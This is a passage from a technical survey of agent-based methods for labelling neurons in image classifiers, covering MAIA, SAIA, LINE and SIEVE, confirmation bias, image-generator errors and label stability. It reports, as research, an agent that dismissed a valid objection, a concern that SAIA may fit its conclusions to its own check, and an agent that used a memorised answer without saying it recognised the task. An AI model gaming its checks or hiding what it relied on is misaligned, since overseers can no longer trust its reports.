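*AnyBottle* (October 2026) first narrows down what needs a label, then uses an agent. It builds a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that bases its decisions on a list of human-readable concepts. The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 components, far more than any one task needs.

The method chooses among them by comparing a simple classifier with a stronger one, called the teacher. In each round, it finds the images on which the simple classifier differs most from the teacher and the regions that only the teacher relies on. It then adds the component that best accounts for the remaining difference. The number of components it selects depends on the task:

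| Task | Components selected, on average |
|---|---|
| Ten easily distinguished ImageNet categories | 34 |
| Ten dog breeds | 37 |
| Ten animals and ten machines | 76 |
| Fifteen kinds of machine | 110 |
| 102 kinds of flower | 166 |
| Seven kinds of skin lesion | 447 |

OpenMAIA names the components only after this selection. For the easiest task, it has to run 34 times instead of 8,192. At the $0.65 per neuron that Oikarinen and colleagues paid for MAIA, that would cost about $22 instead of $5,300, although *AnyBottle* runs its models locally. A person can also check a few dozen names, which the developers recommend. Checking the 447 components for skin lesions would take much longer, and a wrong name could do the most harm in medical imaging.

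The developers chose an agent because, they argue, matching images to words with CLIP often misses a concept's exact boundaries. They don't test this by comparing the agent's names with CLIP's, or measure how many of the agent's names are correct. The agent named one component for the easiest task "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", yet several of the component's strongest images seem to show the handle of a chainsaw. The agent may have been at a disadvantage because it began with a written summary of the four strongest exemplars instead of the images themselves, which took up too much of the model's input.

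### Indirect evidence on which is better

Zaigrajew et al. and Ji et al. mention MAIA but don't test against it. The closest available evidence comes from two separate studies that both include CLIP-Dissect. In the outside test, CLIP-Dissect scored higher than MAIA on both ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. In the LINE study, LINE's labels correlated better with the activations than CLIP-Dissect's on both kinds of network (0.081 against 0.033 on ResNet-50, and 0.026 against 0.007 on the transformer). These results suggest that LINE would beat the version of MAIA in the outside test.

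A second indirect comparison, through Describe-and-Dissect, supports LINE only on ResNet-50. *Beyond Top Activations* reports that Describe-and-Dissect, running on the same small language model that LINE uses, scored higher than MAIA on that network in the outside test. MAIA scored higher on the transformer.

Such chains of comparisons are weak evidence because people judged the photographs in one study while SigLIP judged them in the other, and the two studies used different samples of neurons. Their results for the older methods also conflict. Describe-and-Dissect scored twice as high as CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50 in the LINE study but about the same in the outside test. MAIA also ran on an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and an agent built on a current model might do much better.

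A direct test would give LINE, SIEVE and an agent the same neurons, image generator and number of images. It would score the labels with a measure that penalises those that are too narrow or too broad, and count the neurons for which each method gives no label. It should also include synthetic neurons that respond to something only under a condition, such as to a dog only when it has a leash. If agents are worth their extra complexity, their advantage should be largest on these neurons.

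## Can an agent catch its own wrong conclusions?

An agent can catch some of its wrong conclusions if it has to predict the results of new tests before it finishes. SAIA, the successor to MAIA, does this. On classifiers with known dependencies, its conclusions are more accurate than those of an agent that stops at its first answer. However, when a classifier responds to either of two things, SAIA often fails to notice that it has found only one or neither.

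### Stopping at the strongest image

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief instead of evidence that could refute it. MAIA's developers describe a clear case of it, in which the agent generated an underwater image that activated a neuron more than any of the exemplars did. The agent then stopped experimenting and gave a label that fitted this one image, without testing whether a more general label would fit too.

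MAIA is allowed to update its hypotheses only after it finds higher activations. This rule makes the mistake more likely, because most counterexamples have lower activations than the current record. Suppose the exemplars reach 12 and the underwater image reaches 13.5. An image of a blue curtain with an activation of 11 would suggest that the neuron doesn't need water, and a second underwater scene with an activation of 1 would show that water isn't enough. But the agent couldn't update its hypothesis after either image, because neither exceeds 13.5. It could after an image of a coral reef with an activation of 14, but that image would only support the existing hypothesis.

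The rule also becomes harder to satisfy as the experiment goes on. If all the activations come from the same range, the 21st image has a 1 in 21 chance of having the highest activation so far. The developers even kept the rule for the bias search, where the agent has to find images of an object that get a low probability.

Having a separate instance of GPT-4V describe the images doesn't solve this, because MAIA still chooses which images to generate. SAIA drops the rule about higher activations, and the system prompt in *AnyBottle* only instructs the agent to update its hypotheses after seeing results. That agent still decides when it is confident enough to stop.

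### Do language models look for counterexamples?

Dropping the rule may not be enough, because language models tend to choose confirming tests even without it. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule and let them propose other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers, but someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might try 8-10-12 and 1-3-5 and get a yes to both. A triple that breaks the guess, such as 1-2-3, is more useful because it also gets a yes, which proves the guess wrong. Only 6 of the 29 participants got the rule right on their first attempt.

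The team gave similar puzzles to eight language models, three of which they ran both with and without written reasoning. All 11 versions proposed more triples that fitted their current guess than triples that didn't. GPT-4o, which ran MAIA in the outside test, proposed about four fitting triples for every one that didn't fit, and it found the rule in 11% of games. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed about three for every two, and it found the rule in 73%.

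The team also tried two instructions that psychologists had developed to reduce confirmation bias in people. The table gives the average share of games in which the models found the rule:

| Instruction | Six versions with written reasoning | Five versions without |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42% | 19% |
| Reverse one property of the previous triple | 55% | 25% |
| Look for the rule and its opposite together | 57% | 13% |

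Both instructions helped the models that reason before answering, but looking for two rules at once made the others worse on average.

Testing a guess only with images that fit it can show that the guess is too broad, but not that it is too narrow. Catching a label that is too specific, like the underwater one, therefore requires testing images that don't fit the label.

Even an agent that thinks of the right objection may dismiss it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro that concluded that no model could exceed 85% accuracy on data the agent had made. In its report, the agent raised the correct objection, that its data might be harder than real data, but rejected it for irrelevant reasons. An earlier, easier version of its own data had even led to 100% accuracy. This is a single case from a different field, but it shows why an agent shouldn't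 be the only judge of whether its evidence is good enough.

### How SAIA checks a conclusion

Li and colleagues presented SAIA at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2025. Its experiments on a classifier's score for an object, such as a suit, are much like MAIA's, but a conclusion has to pass a check:

1. The agent experiments until it reaches a conclusion, for example that the classifier prefers suits in corporate settings.
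2. A separate language model writes 20 prompts based on this conclusion. All of them include a suit. Ten add a corporate setting and should score high, while the other ten leave it out and should score low. Everything else varies.
3. A text-to-image model draws the prompts, and the classifier scores the images.
4. If the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart, SAIA stops. Otherwise, the agent receives the images with their scores, along with the ten photographs that scored highest, and starts a new round.

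SAIA runs for at most ten rounds and then returns the conclusion that best matched the classifier's behaviour. Most runs end after two to four rounds.

The instructions for a new round help the agent question its earlier work. They present its conclusion as the idea of "a fellow scientist" and have it group all the high-scoring images, whatever their predicted scores. An image of a suit on a beach that scored high despite a low prediction then appears next to images of suits in offices, and the agent has to explain both. MAIA could have ignored the beach image if its score wasn't a new record.

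A poster by Li and colleagues describes an agent that revised its conclusion about a suit detector. The agent first tested black suits and corporate settings, and concluded that the classifier relied on corporate settings. When this conclusion was checked, some images with a corporate setting scored low and some without one scored high. In the next round, the agent tested suits seen at an angle, then compared men with women, and concluded that the classifier scored suits higher when men wore them. This time the images predicted to score high scored 0.75, 0.65 and 0.72, and those predicted to score low scored 0.27, 0.19 and 0.17.

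### A benchmark with built-in dependencies

To find out whether SAIA's conclusions are correct, Li and colleagues built 130 object detectors that each depend on a known attribute. They resemble MAIA's synthetic neurons. Grounding DINO detects the object, and a second model checks for the attribute. The second model is SigLIP in most cases and FairFace, which estimates people's age and gender, in the rest. There are 18 types of dependency in four groups:

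| What the detector depends on | Detectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Colour or material of the object | 31 | Prefers red buses |
| Setting or state of the object | 40 | Prefers birds on a beach |
| Gender or age of a person | 30 | Prefers aprons worn by women |
| Gender or age, with the usual association reversed | 30 | Prefers aprons worn by men |

The counts come from the paper's lists, which have 131 entries in total, one more than the reported number.

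A number called α sets the strength of the dependency, but the paper explains it ambiguously. The main text describes α as a factor that multiplies the score when the attribute is missing, which would make a higher α a weaker dependency. It also states that a higher α means a stronger one. The appendix mostly supports the second reading, since the detectors' accuracy falls as α rises, although one line there equates α = 1 with no discount. The formula on the poster settles the question. If O(x) is Grounding DINO's score for image x, the detector returns

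- O(x) if the object and the attribute are both present,
- (1 − α) · O(x) if only the object is present,
- a random number between 0 and 0.1 if the object is missing.

For example, suppose that Grounding DINO gives a red bus and a blue bus a score of 0.8 each, and that the detector depends on the colour red. The red bus keeps its 0.8, but the blue bus gets 0.08 with α = 0.9 and 0.4 with α = 0.5. With α = 0.9, the blue bus scores almost as low as an image with no bus. The dependency is harder to discover with α = 0.5, because a partly hidden red bus might also score 0.4.

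### Does reflection do better than repetition?

Li and colleagues gave each conclusion a predictiveness score. A program generates ten images that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low, then uses a threshold to sort the detector's actual scores into high and low. The predictiveness score is the share of the 20 images that the conclusion predicted correctly. If it predicted 17 correctly, the score is 0.85. Guessing would give about 0.5.

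The team compared SAIA with three other methods. The first, modelled on MILAN, describes only the highest-scoring images and runs no experiments. The second is a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model as SAIA but no final check. The third runs ten such agents independently and keeps the conclusion with the highest predictiveness score.

SAIA did better than all three with both α = 0.9 and α = 0.5. The team published these scores only as graphs. SAIA's average score rose over the rounds and approached that of the correct descriptions, the highest any method could be expected to reach. With α = 0.5, the scores were lower and took more rounds to level off. They were also lower for the detectors with reversed associations, such as the one that prefers aprons worn by men, but still improved with more rounds. Li and colleagues think the language model's expectations about the world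 may limit which hypotheses it considers and lead to confirmation bias.

The comparison with ten independent agents tests whether repetition can replace reflection. Repetition works well if each agent has a reasonable chance of finding the right answer. With a chance of 20% each, at least one of ten agents succeeds with probability

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

Agents with the same language model, tools and exemplars are likely to make the same mistakes. If their first hypothesis is nearly always "corporate settings", ten agents may all stop there. SAIA's check shows it which images contradict the hypothesis, which gives it a reason to try another.

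Reflection may also be cheaper than using ten independent agents, but it takes longer, because the agents could run their ten experiments at the same time. A full run of ten rounds of reflection costs about $3, or $0.30 a round, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes. A typical run of two to four rounds costs $0.60 to $1.20 and takes 20 to 80 minutes.

The team also gave GPT-4 two descriptions of each detector, one from SAIA and one from another method, and had it choose the one closer in meaning to the correct description. With α = 0.9, it chose SAIA's in 59% to 62% of cases, depending on the other method. The margins of error are 2 to 3 percentage points, so SAIA's advantage is probably real but modest. A rate of 60% would result, for example, if SAIA's description were clearly better for a fifth of the detectors and GPT-4 picked at random for the rest.

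### Two attributes at once

Some classifiers depend on more than one attribute. Li and colleagues built ten more detectors from five pairs of attributes, such as wooden benches and benches on a beach. Five of the detectors give a high score only if both attributes are present (AND), and five do so if at least one is present (OR). An AND detector resembles a conditional neuron, while an OR detector resembles a polysemantic one. The table shows how many attributes each agent found:

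| Detectors | Agent | Neither | One | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | MAIA-style | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| AND | SAIA | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| OR | MAIA-style | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| OR | SAIA | 3 | 1 | 1 |

SAIA found both attributes for four of the five AND detectors and one of the five OR detectors, while the MAIA-style agent never found both. If the two agents were equally good, a gap as large as the one on the AND detectors would arise by chance about 5% of the time. The gap on the OR detectors is a single detector, which could easily be due to chance.

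Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA does badly on OR detectors because it stops once it has found one attribute. The design of the check makes this likely. Suppose SAIA concludes that a bench detector prefers wooden benches. The check then generates ten wooden benches and ten benches of other materials, in varied settings. If one bench in each group is on a beach, the results are as follows:

- **AND:** Only the wooden bench on the beach scores high, so nine of the ten high predictions are wrong. All ten low predictions are right, and the total is 11 out of 20, or 55%.
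- **OR:** All ten wooden benches score high, as predicted. Of the other ten, only the one on the beach scores high, so the total is 19 out of 20, or 95%.

The same incomplete conclusion fails the check for the AND detector but passes for the OR detector. SAIA would have to look for high-scoring benches that aren't wooden, but a 95% score gives it little reason to continue. CoSy's measures have the same weakness.

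SAIA found neither attribute for three of the OR detectors, so stopping early isn't the only problem. For the bench detector, it concluded that the classifier responded more strongly to traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings. Such benches are often wooden, so SAIA had found something that often occurs with the attribute. Li and colleagues propose a tree-like series of experiments in which the agent must keep looking for more attributes after finding one.

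### Findings on CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two widely used models whose dependencies nobody had built in. For CLIP, the score is the similarity between an image and a text such as "A picture of a scientist". YOLOv8 is an object detector, here trained for self-driving cars, and its score is the detection score for the object. The team then chose real photographs with and without the attributes SAIA had named. The table gives the average score with the attribute, followed by the average without it:

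| Model | Object | What raises the score, according to SAIA | Generated images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Teacher | Classroom | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.25, 0.23 |
| CLIP | Scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22, 0.16 | 0.21, 0.17 |
| YOLOv8 | Cyclist | View from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.18, 0.03 |
| YOLOv8 | Pedestrian | Pedestrian crossing | 0.54, 0.33 | 0.49, 0.07 |

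All the differences on photographs go in the direction SAIA predicted, which is useful evidence that the findings don't only reflect how the image generator draws things. But for CLIP the differences are smaller on photographs than on generated images, falling from 0.06 to 0.01 for wine glasses. The averages alone don't show whether such small differences are larger than the normal variation between photographs.

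For YOLOv8, the differences are larger on photographs. But these photographs aren't matched pairs, so people away from a crossing may also have been smaller, darker or partly hidden. Editing the crossing out of a photograph would be a stricter test. A dependency also isn't necessarily a fault. A classroom is good evidence that an adult is a teacher, but a car has to detect pedestrians wherever they are. The team lets users judge which dependencies are harmful.

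### Better conclusions or only better scores?

SAIA's check is very similar to the predictiveness score, since both generate ten images with a high prediction and ten with a low one, and both reward a conclusion that separates the two groups. SAIA keeps working until its conclusion does well on the check, so its predictiveness score would probably rise even if the conclusion came no closer to the truth. For example, the agent could learn to describe an attribute in words that the image generator happens to draw in a way that gets high scores from the classifier.

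Choosing the conclusion with the highest score can also favor a lucky one. Suppose that ten conclusions would each predict 80% of images correctly in the long run. On a test with 20 images, the best of the ten would score about 93% on average. Using new images for the final score removes this advantage, but not biases from the image generator. Li and colleagues name FLUX.1-dev as the generator for SAIA's check, while their appendix lists DALL-E 3 as the generator "for the evaluation". If this refers to the final scores, they are somewhat more independent of the check because the generator is different.

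SAIA did better than the best of the ten independent agents' conclusions, even though the team chose that conclusion by the predictiveness score itself. This is evidence that SAIA's gain doesn't come only from selection. But unlike the independent agents, SAIA sees which images failed and can adapt its wording to them, so part of its gain could still come from fitting its conclusions to the check.

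GPT-4's choices and the AND detectors are better evidence, because both compare SAIA's conclusions with a known truth. They suggest that reflection improves the conclusions modestly for detectors with one attribute and perhaps a lot for detectors that need two. Neither test used hidden neurons. SAIA is also told from the start which object a classifier is supposed to recognise, while an agent that labels a hidden neuron has to discover this too.

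An agent that revises its answers doesn't always do better than a single pass. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that explains features inside language models by forming hypotheses, running experiments and refining its explanations. It scored about the same as Delphi, an automatic method whose explanations they found to fail 38% of the time. The agent may not have been good enough, but they also ask whether there is a limit to what such scores can measure.

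## What makes a label wrong or unstable?

A label can be wrong because the test images didn't show what the agent asked for, because the tests covered only part of the neuron's response, or because the agent guessed. A label is unstable if other photographs or another run would have led to a different label. Confirmation bias and scores that favour narrow labels also cause mistakes, but the problems below can mislead even an agent that tests its hypotheses carefully.

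### Pictures that don't match the prompt

Stable Diffusion 1.5, MAIA's original image generator, sometimes gives an attribute to the wrong object. Suppose an agent tests whether a neuron responds to red hats by requesting an image of "a brown dog wearing a red hat". If the generator draws a reddish dog in a brown hat, the activation stays low and the agent may wrongly reject the hypothesis.

The label can also change when the image generator fails to draw a concept in some pictures. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 for pictures that show its concept and 1 for pictures that fail to, and the generator draws the concept correctly in two pictures out of five. The average activation is (2 × 10 + 3 × 1) / 5 = 4.6. A method that chooses the concept with the highest average, as LINE does, would instead choose another concept whose pictures all produce an activation of 5.

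Abstract concepts are especially hard for image generators to draw. During LINE's search for the label "weightlifting", the language model also proposed "weighted axis", which scored only 0.16. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that for such phrases, the camera angle and lighting in the prompt often influenced the picture more than the concept did, so the low score doesn't show that the neuron doesn't respond to weighted axes. A better generator helps up to a point. On 100 neurons of a scene classifier, LINE's best concepts produced significantly higher activations with SDXL than with Stable Diffusion 1.5, but switching from SDXL to FLUX made no significant difference.

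Li and colleagues tested how well SAIA handles a faulty image generator by replacing the agent's prompt with an empty one in half of the calls, so that the pictures had nothing to do with the experiment. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the corrupted trials and either ignored the pictures or changed its approach, for example by editing an exemplar instead. But an unrelated picture is about the easiest failure to detect, and SAIA would probably miss subtler errors, such as a hat of the wrong colour, more often.

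A second test gave the image generator a gender bias while SAIA studied a tie detector that depends on the presence of a man. The team replaced "a person" in SAIA's prompts with "a man" in a fixed share of cases and "a woman" in the rest. SAIA found the dependency at every share of men tested (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%), but needed more rounds when the generator favoured men.

The extra rounds make sense because when every picture shows a man, they all score high and nothing suggests that men matter. If the generator draws men 75% of the time, a set of ten pictures will show only men about 6% of the time. At 95%, that rises to about 60%. SAIA could still succeed at 100%, presumably because it could explicitly ask for a woman. The unaltered generator was also biased, and almost always drew a man for "a person wearing a tie". However, the test covered only one detector, and an agent would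 ask for a woman only if gender was among its hypotheses.

The best remedy is to have a separate vision-language model compare each picture with its prompt and discard those that don't match. This should happen before anyone looks at the activations, because otherwise the agent could dismiss exactly those pictures that contradict its hypothesis. Generating several pictures per prompt also helps, and SAIA's instructions include an example that averages the scores of five. Averaging reduces random errors, but not consistent ones, such as an image generator always drawing a man.

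### Edits with side effects

Zaigrajew and colleagues' removal tests show that an edit can mislead by removing too little or by changing too much. For neuron 168 of a scene classifier, the labelled object remained in two of the edited photographs, so the activation could stay high even if the label was right. For neuron 489, most of the removals worked, but the editor also changed unrelated parts of the pictures, and the activation rose in one of six photographs.

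Removing a feature from an image can also change something else, such as the resolution, and that change can lower the activation. This is more dangerous than failing to remove the feature, because the drop appears to confirm the label and nobody has a reason to look for another cause.

The choice of photographs adds to the problem. Researchers usually edit photographs that activate a neuron unusually strongly, so almost any change is more likely to lower the activation than to raise it. Even a slight shift in texture or position could lower it.

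A control edit can separate the effect of removing an object from the side effects of editing. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 for a photograph of a steam train at a station and falls to 2 when an image editor removes the train. The researcher then uses the same editor to remove a bench from the original photograph. If the activation falls only to 9, side effects probably explain about 1 of the 8 points lost. If it falls to 4, they may explain 6, and the evidence for the label "steam train" is weak. The bench should be about as large in the image as the train, and the neuron must not respond to benches.

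Resizing the original and the edited picture in the same way and copying all pixels outside the edited region back from the original also help. Neither step prevents smoke from disappearing along with the train, so that problem needs a separate edit.

### Satellite and medical images

Text-to-image models learn mostly from ordinary pictures, so their images may look nothing like the ones a specialised classifier was trained on. Ji and colleagues measured this effect with two ResNet-18 classifiers, one trained on satellite images from the EuroSAT dataset and the other on photographs of scenes from Places365. WWW is another method that chooses labels from a fixed vocabulary.

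| Method | Activation rate, satellite | Activation rate, scenes | Similarity to category name, satellite | Similarity to category name, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 43.16% | 56.90% | 0.715 | 0.788 |
| WWW | 37.43% | 46.79% | 0.705 | 0.753 |
| SIEVE | 75.45% | 84.40% | 0.739 | 0.783 |

The activation rate, the share of generated pictures that strongly activate a neuron, is lower on satellite images for all three methods. One reason is that the viewpoints differ. For example, a generator is likely to draw a river from the bank, while the classifier was trained only on rivers seen from above. Ji and colleagues show that the generated pictures also differ from the satellite images in texture.

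The scores in the last two columns also fall, so poor pictures can't be the whole explanation. These scores compare the labels of output neurons with the correct category names, and CLIP-Dissect chooses its labels without generating pictures. CLIP is probably worse at matching words to satellite images, so the labels may be wrong before anyone tests them.

With satellite images, SIEVE lost 9 percentage points and CLIP-Dissect lost 14. Ji and colleagues conclude that testing labels reduces the harm, which is plausible, but SIEVE's average excludes the labels that scored badly. If more labels fail on satellite images, SIEVE discards more of them, and its average leaves out much of the loss. WWW, which has no such filter, also lost only about 9 points. The two classifiers also distinguish different categories, so the satellite images may not explain the whole difference.

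Zaigrajew and colleagues expect a similar problem in medical imaging, though they did not measure it, because the language model and image generator may both lack enough medical knowledge. In a hypothetical example from Yan and colleagues, an explanation attributes a chest X-ray classifier's pneumonia diagnosis to a neuron for cloudy areas in the lungs, but the neuron actually responds to markings that a particular hospital puts on its X-rays.

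The generator determines whether generated X-rays would reveal this mistake. If it draws cloudy lungs without the markings, the neuron stays inactive and the wrong label fails the test. If it was trained on the same hospital's X-rays, it may draw the markings too, and the wrong label would pass. A generator that can't draw a convincing X-ray could make every label fail, including correct ones.

Researchers can check generated images on the output neurons, whose correct labels are known. They can generate pictures of each category and compare how strongly these and real images activate the matching neuron, as CoSy did for ordinary photographs. If the generated pictures barely activate the right output neurons, they are unsuitable for testing hidden neurons. Editing real images from the relevant field is then better, because it preserves the viewpoint and texture.

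### Beyond the strongest activations

A label based on the strongest activations can be correct for those images and still miss most of what a neuron does. In ResNet-50, the usual 15 exemplars account for well under 1% of a neuron's effect.

Researchers have tried several kinds of longer explanation to cover a neuron's weaker activations as well. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, Compositional Explanations joined concepts by logic, as in "cat OR dog", but still explained only the highest activations. The later Clustered Compositional Explanations divides a neuron's activations into five ranges and explains each one separately. A neuron that responds strongly to skiing and weakly to dogs could then get both labels.

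Linear Explanations covers the whole range with its weighted sum of concepts. For a neuron described as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", the predicted activation for an image x is

3 · P(dog in x) + 2 · P(cat in x).

The probabilities come from either the dataset's labels or SigLIP. A picture that certainly shows only a dog gets 3, only a cat gets 2, both gets 5, and neither gets 0. Unlike "cat OR dog", the formula shows which animal matters more. It also gives a predicted activation for every image, so anyone can check it against weak activations as well as strong ones.

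Ji and colleagues object that low activations can lead to ambiguous interpretations. A neuron's weak responses may have no common theme, and a method that must label them will then produce a false label. The objection is reasonable, but it can be tested for each neuron by checking whether the label for a low range predicts which new photographs produce activations in that range. The label describes something real if it predicts better than chance; otherwise, the range should stay unlabelled.

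An agent could use the same idea with little extra work. Instead of 15 exemplars, it could start with five photographs from each of five activation ranges, 25 in total. Researchers studying the curve detectors did something similar by hand and learned what weakly activated the neuron. The agent's instructions would also have to change, because an agent looking only for the maximum has no reason to follow up on the other 20 photographs.

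### Would other photographs have given the same label?

Labels often change when the photographs do. Yan and colleagues measured this with the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate how much a result depends on the particular data. It works as follows:

1. Draw photographs at random from the dataset until the new set is as large as the original. The same photograph can come up more than once, so on average about 37% of the originals are missing from the new set.
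2. Run the labelling method on the new set and record the label.
3. Repeat both steps 100 times and count how often each label appears.

The team tried this with two methods on three networks. The table gives the share of runs that produced a neuron's most common label, followed by the number of different labels needed to cover 90% of the runs. Both are averages over neurons.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt |
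|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 66.9%, 3.1 labels | 51.2%, 5.9 labels | 53.7%, 5.6 labels |
| Network Dissection | 79.2%, 2.1 labels | 91.3%, 1.3 labels | 27.8%, 7.0 labels |

On the vision transformer, CLIP-Dissect's most common label appeared in only about half of the runs, so a single run could easily have produced a different one. Neither method is always more stable, since Network Dissection did best on the transformer and worst on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. The team suggests that Network Dissection is more stable on ResNet-50 because it uses the location of a concept in the image, but this wasn't enough on ConvNeXt.

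Some changes of label are harmless. Depending on the number of photographs, CLIP-Dissect labelled one ResNet-50 neuron "signage", "slogan" or "merchandising", which could all describe pictures of shop signs. Another neuron's labels included "python" and "reptiles", which are compatible, but also "sculpture", which is unrelated to them. The percentages count both kinds of change, so they overstate how often the meaning changes.

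Yan and colleagues address this by reporting a set of labels instead of one. Their method, Bootstrap Explanation, starts with the most common label and adds the next most common until the set covers at least 95 of the 100 runs. Suppose the counts are 60 for "dog", 25 for "puppy", 8 for "terrier", 4 for "fur" and 3 for "grass". The first three cover 93 runs, so the method adds "fur" and stops at 97. A reader can see from this set that the neuron has something to do with dogs and that the exact label is uncertain.

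The team also proves a lower bound on the probability that such a set contains the right label. The bound requires the right label to be in the vocabulary and to have a true score higher than every other label's by a fixed margin. It rises with more photographs and a larger margin.

These conditions are hard to meet because a vocabulary of single words may not contain the right label, and near-synonyms such as "dog" and "puppy" may have almost the same score. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all reuse the same photographs, so a label can be stable across runs and still be wrong. If every dog in the dataset stands on grass, the same is true in every resampled set, and the method could label a dog neuron "grass" all 100 times.

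A second result explains why words with similar scores change places in the ranking. If a method scores every word in its vocabulary and each measured score is within r of the true one, the true score of the top-ranked word is at most 2r below that of the best word. The limit is 2r because the top-ranked word's measured score may be r too high while the best word's is r too low.

Take IoU, for example. With 20,000 candidate words, and 2,500 photographs that fit the label, activate the neuron or do both, r is at most

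√( ln(2 × 20,000 / 0.05) / (2 × 2,500) ) ≈ 0.05,

with 95% probability. The chosen word's true IoU could thus be about 0.10 below the best word's. Four times as many photographs would halve the gap. For the AUC and a concept that appears in 0.1% of 50,000 photographs, the gap could reach 0.74, which makes the guarantee almost worthless. These are worst cases, but in simulations with such a rare concept, the AUC was also much less reliable than IoU.

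Resampling is fast for CLIP-Dissect because the program computes the activations only once. On ConvNeXt, 100 runs added roughly 30% to the running time with about 1,200 candidate concepts. With 20,000 words, they more than doubled it, to a little over ten minutes. An agent such as MAIA has to repeat its experiments from the beginning for each run. At the $0.65 per neuron that Oikarinen and colleagues paid for MAIA, 100 runs would cost $65 for a single neuron.

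### Repeating the run

An agent's label can change even if the photographs stay the same. The language model generates text partly at random, so the agent may start with a different hypothesis and then run different experiments. The agent may also return no label, as MAIA sometimes did in the outside test.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* has more detailed figures, but for an agent that explains parts of language models. The agent studied attention heads, which move information between words, and sorted them into groups with the same function. The researchers repeated the analysis three times per task and the sorting five times per analysis. They scored each grouping by swapping the weights of two heads and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Heads with the same function should be interchangeable, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together.

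The agent's scores varied widely between runs. On a task about completing acronyms, its best grouping scored 0.30 and its average was −0.02, while the human experts' grouping scored 0.16. A team that saw only the best run would have concluded that the agent was better than the experts, when it was worse on average.

A few repeat runs are worthwhile for any important label, but they can't establish that it is stable. If a label appears in 55% of all possible runs, five runs will still all produce it about 5% of the time. Free-text labels also need to be compared by meaning, because "dog face" and "muzzle of a dog" may describe the same finding. One way to do this is to generate pictures for both labels and check whether they activate the neuron equally.

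### Memorised and guessed answers

An agent can give the right answer without learning it from its experiments. The evidence is from the same *Pitfalls* study and concerns language models. The researchers compared their agent's explanations with six published analyses, and the agent seemed competitive with the human experts. They then asked Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, what it knew about one of the analyses, without letting it run any experiments.

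The analysis explains how a small language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Claude listed the numbers of the attention heads involved and described what each does. GPT-5, which judged the agent's answers, also showed signs of familiarity with the analysis.

The memorisation was easy to overlook. Claude never mentioned during its experiments that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the published terms. Its answers also weren't perfect, even though it had effectively seen the solution. On another task, Claude showed no sign of having memorised the analysis but could still guess much of the mechanism from the task alone.

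To find out whether the agent used its results at all, the researchers mixed them with a randomly shuffled version. For a noise level α between 0 and 1, the agent received

(1 − α) · original result + α · shuffled result.

Accuracy fell sharply once α exceeded 0.7, so the agent relied on its experiments. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed. Claude may have filled the gaps from memory or recognised the pattern despite the noise, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

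These findings don't show how often agents memorise labels for neurons in image classifiers. The risk is probably greatest for well-known neurons such as the curve detectors of InceptionV1, which several articles describe and identify by number. Testing agents on randomly chosen neurons in a newly trained network reduces this risk. Guessing is harder to rule out, because an agent that sees 15 pictures of dogs will suggest "dogs" as the label whatever its experiments show.

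A shuffling test would also work for image classifiers. The researcher gives the agent the usual exemplars but secretly returns activations from a different neuron. An agent that follows the evidence should abandon its first hypothesis, while one that guesses will keep it. SAIA's benchmark tests the same ability using detectors with reversed associations.

### Errors in the reference answers

An agent can also lose points for a correct answer because the reference answer is wrong. The *Pitfalls* study found such a case in the language model Pythia-160M. Human researchers had described one attention head as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token (a word or word fragment) just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. The study checked 150 text samples and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

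When an agent and an expert disagree about what a neuron responds to, testing the neuron on new images is a better way to check their labels than relying on the expert's reputation.

Tests that use photographs still need someone to decide what each photograph shows, and people make mistakes there too. Oikarinen and colleagues measured a 13% error rate, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 10 of 1,000 photographs show a lizard, a rater with that error rate will correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others, so more than nine out of ten marked photographs will show no lizard.

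The team's solution is to combine the ratings with an estimate of how likely the concept was in the first place. Let π be this prior probability, η the error rate, and k the number of raters, all of whom say yes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the photograph really shows the concept is

π(1 − η)ᵏ / ( π(1 − η)ᵏ + (1 − π)ηᵏ ).

With η = 13%, the formula gives:

| Raters who all say yes | Prior of 1% | Prior of 50% |
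|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 87% |
| 2 | 31% | 98% |
| 3 | 75% | 99.7% |

A simple majority vote would treat all six cases as certain. The prior can be the same for every photograph, or it can come from SigLIP, which rates a lizard as more likely to appear in a photograph of a lizard than in a photograph of a bus. Oikarinen and colleagues found that their method needs about a fifth as many ratings for the same accuracy.

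The formula assumes raters make mistakes independently. If a toy lizard fools one person, it will probably fool the next one too, so the true probability is lower than the one in the table. A prior from SigLIP also brings SigLIP's mistakes into what is supposed to be a human judgement.
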